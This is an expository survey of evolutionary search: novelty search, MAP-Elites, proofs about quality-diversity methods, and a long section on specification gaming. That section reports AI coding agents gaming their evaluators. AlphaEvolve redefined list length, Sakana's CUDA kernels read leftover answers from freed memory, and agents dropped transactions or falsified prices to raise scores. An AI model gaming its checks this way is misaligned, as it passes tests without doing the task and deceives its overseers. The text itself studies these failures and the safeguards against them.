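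Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes. NEAT evolved the neural networks that steered the robots, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. One version used a fitness function that rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, and both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. The second version used novelty search, with each robot's final position as the description of its behaviour. The third gave every robot a random score. They ran each version 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

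| Maze | Selection by | Runs that solved it | Average evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Random score | 21 | not given |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Random score | 4 | not given |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Lehman and Stanley report three successes for closeness in one place and four in another, but the comparison holds either way. NEAT's grouping of networks into species did not prevent the failure, because networks with different wiring can all end up in the same dead end.

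A different objective might have worked. For example, a score based on the remaining distance along the route, instead of straight through the walls, would not have rewarded the dead ends. But the designer would need a map of the maze to compute that score, and equivalent information is unavailable for most practical problems.

In a second test, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres when selection rewarded distance. The best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with distance-based selection. More than 40% of the distance-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. A robot that lunges forward and falls can cover more ground than one that is only beginning to step rhythmically, so selecting for distance discards the more promising movement.

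### The choice of behaviour description

Novelty search ignores the objective, but the person who sets it up usually considers the objective when choosing how to describe behavior. Describing a robot by its final position suits a maze because the goal is a position. When Lehman and Stanley instead described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. That description treats robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far away, so a robot in a dead end can make a useful one elsewhere seem less novel.

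Coarse descriptions did much less harm when they grouped neighbouring positions. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into grids of different sizes and recorded only the square where the robot stopped. The search did noticeably worse only with the two coarsest grids, which had four and 16 squares. With 16 squares, it needed an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as with exact positions.

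Adding detail to the description of behaviour did little harm either. Recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial produced 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly. This does not necessarily contradict the view of Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces, because the number of measurements is a poor guide to how many behaviours are possible. The maze walls limited where the robot could go, however often its position was recorded.

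Removing two outer walls from the maze did much more damage, because robots could then leave it and stop at endless new places without learning to steer through it. Novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs and search using the closeness score in two, not a significant difference. Novelty search therefore needs a task that limits the possible behaviours, or a description that leaves out irrelevant ones. Lehman and Stanley also note that novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it finds one, and suggest tuning its best results with an ordinary search.

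### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search combines the two aims by rewarding performance separately within each kind of behaviour. In MAP-Elites, the most widely used version, the user chooses a few traits and divides their possible values into cells. Each cell holds its elite, the best candidate found so far whose trait values fall within that cell.

```
score a batch of random candidates and measure their traits
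put each in its cell, keeping only the best in each cell
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a filled cell at random and vary a copy of its elite
    score the child and measure its traits
    if the child's cell is empty, or its elite scores lower:
        put the child in the cell
return the whole map
```

Suppose the score is a robot's speed in metres per second and the traits are its height and weight. Partway through a run, the map might look like this.

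| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.2 | 2.0 | empty |
| Heavy | 0.8 | empty | 0.5 |

The algorithm chooses the light robot of medium height and makes a child that turns out tall and light, with a speed of 0.3. The child is slower than every robot on the map, but it stays because its cell is empty. Its own child might be tall and heavy with a speed of 0.9, which would be fast enough to replace the elite in the tall, heavy cell. A light, medium-height robot with a speed of 1.8 would be discarded because it doesn't beat the elite in its own cell, although it is faster than the elites of all the other cells.

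Keeping weak candidates in their own cells can help a search escape a trap. For the four-bit trap, each cell can hold strings with a given number of ones, from zero to four. Flipping one bit of 0000 gives 1000, which scores only 2 but fills an empty cell. The strings 1100 and 1110 fill the next two cells, and one more flip produces 1111. If each mutation flips one random bit, MAP-Elites needs about 26 children on average to get there, compared with 16 for random guessing. In a 20-bit trap of the same form, however, MAP-Elites needs about 1,100 children and random guessing about a million. A hill climber that flips one bit at a time would never leave the string of zeros.

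Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that look at eight pixels and report whether both halves of the image contain an object. The map had 512 by 512 cells, with one axis for a network's total connection cost and the other for how far it divides into separate modules. They ran each method 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more cells than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, and its best network performed better. The best network in a cell often had ancestors in distant parts of the map. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so these results are weaker evidence than the significance tests suggest.

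Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that a map of many cells also takes many evaluations to fill. With ten divisions per trait, two traits make 100 cells and six make a million. Dividing the space into a fixed number of irregular regions avoids this growth but groups less similar candidates together.

### A proof that diversity can help

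Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates. Both used the same mutation and the same number of random starting candidates, and the other algorithm's population size equalled the number of cells in MAP-Elites. Any difference in performance must therefore come from the rule for replacing candidates. In MAP-Elites a child competes only with the elite in its own cell, while in the other algorithm it competes with the worst member of the whole population.

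One of their two problems is set cover, where the goal is to find the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every required element. Suppose there are 19 elements and 20 sets. One set contains every element and costs 2²⁰, or about a million. Each of the other 19 sets contains a different element and costs 1, so the best solution is to choose those 19 sets, for a total cost of 19.

The score penalises uncovered elements first and cost second. If every collection in the population contains only the large set, adding a small set raises the cost, and removing the large one leaves elements uncovered. The score improves only if all 20 bits flip at once, which swaps the large set for the 19 small ones. MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of elements covered, so it also keeps the empty collection once it finds it. From there it can add small sets one at a time, covering one element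 at a cost of 1, two at a cost of 2 and so on, until the 19 small sets replace the large one in the last cell.

Qian and colleagues prove that for any set cover problem with m elements, MAP-Elites finds a solution costing at most ln m + 1 times the optimum. Its expected time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No polynomial-time method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. On the example above, the rival's expected time to find a solution better than the large set grows exponentially with the number of sets.

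The other problem is choosing a limited number of items when each addition brings diminishing returns, as in placing sensors. MAP-Elites groups solutions into cells by the number of items chosen, and it reaches at least 63% of the optimum in polynomial expected time. On one constructed example, the competing algorithm needs exponential expected time to get much beyond half the optimum.

The average running time can be exponential even if most runs succeed. The proof for set cover relies on a population in which one initial collection contains only the large set, and copies of that collection then take over. With 20 sets, this would happen in fewer than one in 10²⁰ runs, but escaping takes so long that these runs still dominate the average. Typical runs would probably get stuck on this example too. Collections with the large set cover everything, so they soon displace the others, and selection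 then removes their small sets. The proof does not establish how often runs get stuck this way.

The proofs also depend on the choice of cells, which in both cases measure progress towards a complete solution. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) took a similar approach to finding the cheapest set of links that connects every site in a network. They used one cell for each number of disconnected parts and proved that MAP-Elites finds the optimum in polynomial expected time. Well-known exact methods also solve this problem quickly, so the result is more useful for understanding MAP-Elites than for designing networks.

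### Rewarding intermediate steps

MAP-Elites keeps low-scoring candidates without predicting which will be useful. Designers who know some useful steps can reward them directly. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) measured how much such rewards matter in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

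The hardest task was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The programs had only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 when both input bits are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic functions.

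A program that performed a rewarded function ran faster, so it could copy itself sooner. The simplest functions doubled its speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Lenski and colleagues varied which of the eight simpler functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
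| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU succeeded, even though they tested more distinct programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. These populations had no logic rewards to guide them toward EQU, so the comparison shows the value of adding a signal where there was none. It does not test whether rewards can overcome a misleading signal.

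No single intermediate step was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the simpler rewards, with ten populations for each, and EQU evolved at least once in every case. The share of populations that evolved EQU fell from 46% to 34%, but this drop could be due to chance. A designer may therefore not need to know the exact path to a solution, as long as the rewards support several paths.

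In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, its appearance depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, 18 of them harmful when they occurred. The last step before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but undoing that mutation in the first program to perform EQU removed EQU as well. The program's score was a poor guide to what its descendants would achieve, a problem that also affects agents that rewrite their own code.

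The size of each reward also matters. In the traced population, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed the AND function. The program gained a factor of 32 and lost a factor of 4, so its reward rose eightfold. If AND had been worth more than EQU, the same mutation would have lowered the score, and selection would have worked against it. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful without the EQU reward. Rewards for intermediate steps can therefore create a new trap if they make a partial solution worth more than the complete one.

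## When a design satisfies the score but not its purpose

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Selection keeps any design that scores well, regardless of how, so this requires no intention to cheat. If a partial solution scores higher than the complete one, the problem is the score, and a better search only finds the partial solution sooner.

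An exhaustive search would solve a deceptive problem such as the four-bit trap, because it would score all 16 strings and find that 1111 scores highest. It would not help if the highest-scoring candidate were useless. Methods that counter deception don't help with this either. For example, if the evaluator overrates a useless design, MAP-Elites will store that design as the best in its cell.

A flaw in the fitness function, the simulator, the test suite or the measuring code (which runs the candidate and records the result) can let a design score well without serving its purpose. Some cases fit more than one of these categories, but distinguishing them helps show what to fix.

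### Rewarding the wrong quantity

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked the field's mailing lists for first-hand accounts of unexpected results and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. Some describe welcome surprises, and the selection favoured striking cases, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

In one account, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks in 1994. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

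A tall tower that falls over can score higher for speed than an early crawler. As a rough example, a 10-metre tower that topples during a 10-second test moves its centre about 5 metres sideways, for an average speed of 0.5 metres per second. A crawler that covers 3 metres in that time scores only 0.3. A mutation that lengthens a block raises the tower's score immediately, while crawling requires several joints to move in a useful order. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before measuring its speed.

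Peter Krcah tried two scores for evolving creatures that jump, and both had loopholes. The first was the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some very tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. These creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

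The scores looked like a breakthrough, and Krcah discovered the problem only by watching the creatures move. Other designs satisfy every stated requirement but are obviously faulty to an expert. One evolved lens system outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit thickness.

### Errors in the simulator

A fitness function that would work in the physical world can still reward useless designs if the simulator contains a mistake. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the brake pressure on the drums. A good solution had to stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on it, the cable or the pilot.

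Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold numbers up to 65,535, and adding one returns it to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no force and no stress, and gave a perfect score to software that would have destroyed the aircraft.

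Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a subtler error while evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. A cell falling at 1 metre per second moves 1 millimetre between checks for contact with the ground if each step lasts a thousandth of a second, but 5 centimetres if each step lasts a twentieth of a second, so it can end up well below the surface. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cell upwards, which gave the robot energy that a real robot would not have gained.

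The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so these pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact and changed how the time step was calculated. No single part of the simulator was plainly wrong. The long time steps were harmless for most robots, but evolution favoured the few bodies for which they caused problems.

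Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in such failures because they expose hidden bugs. Feldt's experience led him to propose using evolution to test software. But fixing one bug does not guarantee that no others remain. When William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the best-scoring result placed every atom at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

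### Tests that a broken program can pass

Automated program repair uses a test suite as its fitness function. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and the system searches for an edited version that passes them all. GenProg, a well-known repair system, uses genetic programming and favours programs that pass more tests.

In one trial, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. A human programmer would rarely submit such a repair, so the test writers had not guarded against it.

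GenProg's developers claimed repairs for 55 bugs in real software. Qi and colleagues re-examined those repairs in 2015 and found that very few were correct and many just deleted functionality. For example, if a program crashes when it opens a damaged image, deleting the code that opens images stops the crash. The edited program then passes every test unless one of them opens an intact image. Qi and colleagues also built a repair system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as GenProg. Passing the tests was therefore poor evidence that a bug had been repaired, and the evolutionary search had added little to plain deletion.

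Adding more tests doesn't help if they all share a pattern that a design can exploit. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The edible objects changed at random every generation, so networks could not inherit the answers. However, food and poison always alternated. The best networks ignored almost all of their inputs and did the opposite of whatever had just earned a reward. They could pass any number of tests in that order. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

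Gaps in the tests can also leave a program unreliable even when it uses no obvious trick. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asked for a program that worked for a grid of any size. They scored the programs only on perfect-square sizes, such as 36, so the score did not favour a general method. AlphaEvolve found programs that gave the best possible tiling for all of those sizes, but one of them performed inconsistently at other sizes.

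### Faults in the measuring code

In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct output stored in text files. After several generations, one candidate deleted those files. The evaluator then had nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and every other program it scored, although the programs were clearly still broken.

A similar failure occurred in the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models and evolution to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs, and the company claimed large speedups. After outside users questioned the results, Sakana publicly acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

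If an evaluator computes the correct answer first and then releases the memory that held it, a kernel can score well without doing any work. When the kernel requests memory for its own answer, it may receive the same memory, with the correct numbers still in it. It can then return those numbers without computing anything, so it passes the comparison and runs very fast.

### Schedules that leave out the work

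Two studies from 2026 examined language-model systems closely enough to count such failures. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolutionary coding agents: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each agent 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. One task was to put database transactions in an order that finishes them quickly. The score depends on the makespan, the time that the schedule takes:

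score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

Each evaluation used three workloads of 100 transactions. The official evaluator checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. With four transactions, it would accept 3, 1, 4, 2 and reject 3, 1, 3, 2 for repeating a transaction, but it would also accept a schedule containing only transaction 3. The table shows the best program from each agent.

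| Agent | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. It scored about five times as high as independent sampling, the control in which the language model writes many separate programs and the user keeps the best. Of the three programs compared, the only one that scheduled every transaction had the lowest score.

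OpenEvolve's program is more worrying in practice because its 13% gain over EvoX looks like ordinary progress, while a score five times higher than expected looks suspicious. The program completed two of the workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. A programming mistake that lost those transactions would have produced the same gain, and no one could tell from the score alone whether the cause was a mistake or a better schedule.

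### Broadcast plans with false prices

The same team audited the best programs from these tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026). They found a second kind of exploit in Cloudcast, where the goal is to find the cheapest way to send data to several destinations over a cloud network. The data is split into partitions, and a plan lists the links that each partition should use.

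The simulator calculated a plan's cost from link data in the plan itself instead of the task's network data. Suppose a link costs $0.09 per gigabyte but the plan lists it at $0.01. Sending 100 gigabytes costs $9, but the simulator records $1. Every partition still arrives, so the plan passes a delivery check. Running the program again gives the same wrong cost, and only a comparison with the original network data reveals the error.

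The table shows what the audit found in the best program from each run, with results from all three agents combined. It includes 113 of the 120 Cloudcast runs because the best programs from the other seven could not be rerun.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 | Run again and count transactions |
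| Cloudcast | Plans that deliver no data | 2 of 113 | Run again and count partitions |
| Cloudcast | Plans with false prices | 2 of 113 | Compare with the original network |
| PRISM | Servers that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | Read the success rate in the log |
| Circle packing | No faulty programs found | 0 of 120 | The evaluator checks the output |
| Heilbronn triangles | No faulty programs found | 0 of 120 | The evaluator checks the output |

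PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, had by far the most faulty winners. These programs did not affect the reported results because Oved and colleagues excluded them using the share of requests served, which the log already recorded. In the last two tasks, both geometry problems, the evaluator validates the complete output. A good check therefore seems to matter more than the choice of agent, although five tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

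The main runs used gpt-5-mini. With a second model, gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winning schedules that Oved and colleagues examined included every transaction, but three Cloudcast winners gave false prices. The second model might still produce the scheduling exploit, because even if its true rate were also 3 in 120, 118 runs would have about a 5% chance of showing none.

### What AlphaEvolve users report

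Users of AlphaEvolve describe similar problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. It calls reward hacking a frequent failure but doesn't give a rate. In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote a new type of list and changed what its length meant. The fixed evaluation function had relied on the evolved program's own object for the length. Another user found that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating".

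In mathematical problems, the evaluator's weakness is often an approximation. For example, an evaluator may need to confirm that a function never falls below zero, but it can test only a finite number of points. If it tests only whole numbers, it will accept −sin²(πx), which equals zero at every whole number and is negative everywhere else. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited similar approximations.

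A tolerance in the score can let a design pass without solving the problem. In one case, AlphaEvolve searched for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at exactly the same distance from it. According to *math discovery at scale*, the first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Eight vertices in two tight bunches of four can then pass, because each vertex is almost equally far from all four in the opposite bunch. Georgiev and colleagues then divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that bunching the vertices made the score worse. With the corrected score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

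An evaluator that includes a language model can also fail because the model leaks the answer. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a game in which its programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for each simple question it put to a cheap language model, which had been given the function and told not to reveal it. However, when a program asked whether the function was periodic, the model sometimes began its reply by writing out the function. Soon the highest-scoring programs were those that obtained such replies fastest.

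Georgiev and colleagues then accepted only "yes" or "no" as an answer. This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often got difficult questions wrong. A more capable model might have done better, but it was too expensive to use because scoring one program took hundreds of calls.

### Why selection finds rare exploits

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on transaction scheduling produced the three-transaction exploit, which suggests a chance of about 5% per run. A researcher who ran the agent once would probably never see it. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is

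1 − 0.95^k

If each run has a 1-in-20 chance of finding the exploit, the chance that at least one run finds it is 14% for three runs, 40% for ten and 87% for 40. The exploit scores far above any legitimate schedule, so it ranks first whenever it appears and can determine the result of most 40-run experiments.

The estimate is rough, since two cases in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 17%. The best of 40 runs would be an exploit about 22% of the time at the lower rate and almost always at the higher one. Reporting the average instead of the best would reduce the effect, but people who want a design will choose the best one.

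Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. Once a program scores far higher than its rivals, it is likely to become a parent, and many of its children inherit its flaw. In the worst scheduling run, one rare proposal redirected much of the remaining search. The 69 highest-ranked programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

This makes evolution more sensitive to faults in the evaluator than ordinary testing is. A check that wrongly passes one bad program in 4,000 would be adequate for many purposes, but 40 runs of 200 proposals produce 8,000 programs, so about two bad ones would pass even without selection. If their scores are inflated, the search copies them and the user sees them. Independent sampling carries the same risk when it keeps the highest-scoring program, although the exploit cannot spread to later samples.

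### Safeguards and what they miss

The strongest safeguard is an exact verifier, which checks the complete result without approximation. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication methods pass such a test. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that mathematical discoveries by AI need either a proof that a computer can check or certification by an expert. But an exact verifier checks only the stated requirements, so it would have accepted the 20-metre lens.

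Requiring exact checks can also narrow the search. Ordinary decimal arithmetic can't reliably test whether a point lies exactly on a line, so for one problem Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction made exact checks possible but excluded some arrangements of points and lines.

A strict pass-or-fail test gives the search little guidance. Georgiev and colleagues wanted seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius, each touching all the others. Counting the pairs that touch would have given no credit for near misses, so they scored how far each pair was from touching. This worked better and reduced the total error to about 10⁻²³, though an error that small does not prove that an exact solution exists. A sensible compromise is to use an approximate score during the search and an exact check before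 accepting the result.

Coverage checks confirm that a program has processed all of its input. Oved and colleagues point out that they would not have needed any of their re-runs if they had recorded one coverage number for each candidate. The check must require complete coverage if the task does. A threshold of 80% would have rejected the schedule with three transactions but accepted the one with 255. Coverage checks also don't test whether the program reports its costs correctly, so they miss the false prices in Cloudcast.

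Recomputing the score from trusted inputs catches those prices, because the evaluator takes only the choice of links from the candidate and looks up the prices itself. The evaluator could likewise stop the list with a false length by copying its numbers into an ordinary list before counting them. Running candidates without access to the evaluator's files would protect the stored answers in the GenProg experiment. These measures don't help when the trusted calculation is wrong, as when Feldt's simulator computed the braking force itself and got zero.

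A held-out test uses cases that played no part in selection, so it can expose a program that has only fitted the original tests. New cases alone may not be enough, because some shortcuts work on any case. The transaction evaluator already drew its workloads at random, but a program could still raise its score by skipping transactions. The held-out evaluator therefore also needs different checks, preferably written by someone else. If users repeatedly choose among designs by their held-out scores, those scores become part of selection too.

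Charles Ofria found that even a separate test can shape what evolves. He was studying programs that copy themselves and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied faster than its parent, but copying speeds eventually rose. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they weren't removed.

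Ofria then varied the test inputs to match normal conditions, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the functions that speed up copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors. Agents that modify their own code raise the same difficulty, since they may also be able to change the check.

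Critiquing an evaluator before a run takes much less time and computation than discovering a flaw several days into it. The AlphaEvolve interface has a language model check the evaluator for known loopholes, and lets users try it on a small test first. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that this caught common problems, but others still emerged during the search. The interface's developers concede that the evidence for such tools is limited, and they did not measure how many loopholes the critique missed. A list of known exploits is also least useful for a new kind of task.

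Re-running the winning program exposes scores that depended on a lucky workload or a temporary fault. Oved and colleagues needed only about six re-runs per run, instead of 200, because they went through each run in order and re-ran a candidate only if its recorded score beat the best one that had already passed. But re-running an unchanged evaluator reproduces its mistakes, so they found the scheduling exploit only because they also counted transactions.

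People can notice faults that no automatic check covers, as Krcah did when he watched his creatures. AlphaEvolve's users also relied heavily on pictures of the evolved constructions, because the programs could exceed 1,000 lines. But finding an exploit afterwards does not recover the search effort it took from legitimate designs. In three of the scheduling runs, the highest-ranked programs in the archive were all exploits, and Oved and colleagues had to leave those runs out of their comparison.

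## Why evolved designs are hard to predict

Predicting the outcome of an evolutionary search means predicting how long it will take, what it will find, and how the result will behave in new conditions. Theory can predict the time for some simple problems, but this does not help to predict the other two. A design can pass every test and still fail in use, because people will run it in conditions that the evaluator never tried.

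### How long the search takes

The best-known result concerns an algorithm with one parent, a string of n bits scored by its number of ones. At each step the algorithm copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1/n, and keeps the copy as the new parent if its score is no worse.

Suppose i bits are still zero. The child improves if exactly one of those bits flips and nothing else changes, which happens with a probability of at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/i steps. Adding up the waits from n zeros down to one gives

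expected steps ≤ en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of n, so the time is of order n log n. The limit is about 1,410 steps for 100 bits and about 20,300 for 1,000 bits. The last zero accounts for up to 272 of the 1,410 steps, because the algorithm has to flip one particular bit and leave the other 99 unchanged.

Nobody can use this result to predict what the search will find, because the proof relies on knowing in advance that the string of ones is best. In a real problem nobody knows the best design, and many different designs may share the same score. The result also doesn't show how a design will perform under new conditions. Suppose each string described a bridge, and the bridge described by all ones collapsed in a high wind. If the score were still the number of ones, the proof would hold and the algorithm would find that bridge in the same time.

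### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the classic example of an unpredictable design, a circuit evolved at the University of Sussex on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells.

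The circuit had to distinguish two square-wave tones, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The waves repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, but each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than its parts take to react. A designer would normally time the waves with a clock or components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither.

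The population contained 50 candidates, each encoded as a string of 1,800 bits. The evaluator loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output for each tone. The score rose with the difference between the two averages. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed because small improvements did not raise the score.

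At the start, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. Around generation 2,550, the output showed waveforms that, in Thompson's view, a digital designer would find absurd. The behaviour looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones to the circuits.

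To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to remain active. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Most caused only slight damage when fixed, such as a short delay or an occasional false pulse, but one was essential. Thompson suggested that these unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

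The circuit also depended on its temperature and on the piece of silicon it ran on. It worked perfectly across the temperatures the population had experienced during evolution, a span of about 10°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or let it cool to 23.5°C, the output flickered for one of the tones. Loading the best circuit onto a different part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Performance also fell on a second chip of the same model.

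But the circuit did respond sensibly to tones that were not used during its evolution, although the fitness function did not require it to. At its usual temperature, it treated tones above 4.5 kHz like the 10 kHz tone and tones below 1.6 kHz like the 1 kHz tone.

### What later analysis explained

Further tests showed that whenever the input goes high, all activity in the circuit's feedback loops stops within a few tens of nanoseconds, and the circuit stays inactive until the input falls. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, its output correctly shows whether the pulse lasted 50 or 500 microseconds. Something in the chip must record the length of the pulse while the logic is inactive.

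Bird and Layzell suggest in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that this may be parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of electric charge in a circuit's parts, but nobody confirmed it. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour, so the effect appears to depend on how the FPGA is made.

The analysis did explain how the rest of the circuit turns that small effect into a steady output. It also explained how the unconnected cells affect the circuit. They lie on or beside the paths of signals whose delays must be almost exactly right, and they change those delays slightly.

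Some circuits with feedback work for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which short evaluations would not reveal. The tests showed that every high half of the input wave returns this circuit to the same logical state, so a fault is unlikely to build up over time. An engineer can therefore sometimes rule out a particular failure without understanding the whole design.

### A circuit that became a radio

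Bird and Layzell describe a related experiment with ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The aim was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal) without capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs came within 1% of the target frequency. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They had picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance that a receiver of this kind needs. The fitness function had made this possible by rewarding a strong output even if it was only noise. It rewarded noise because transistors almost never start oscillating by chance and the search needed some early guidance. The radio signals stayed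 steady for the two milliseconds of each measurement, which was long enough for a good score.

This was specification gaming, since an amplifier is not an oscillator. But circuits that did oscillate as intended also had hidden dependencies. One kind worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because the instrument gave current a path to ground. Others stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading them made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

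An engineer could not have predicted any of this from a list of components, because the designs used whatever was present during evolution, including the room. Bird and Layzell also see an advantage in this, since evolution had in effect produced a sensor that nobody had specified. This could not have happened in simulation, because a simulator contains only the influences its programmer chose to include.

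### The reality gap

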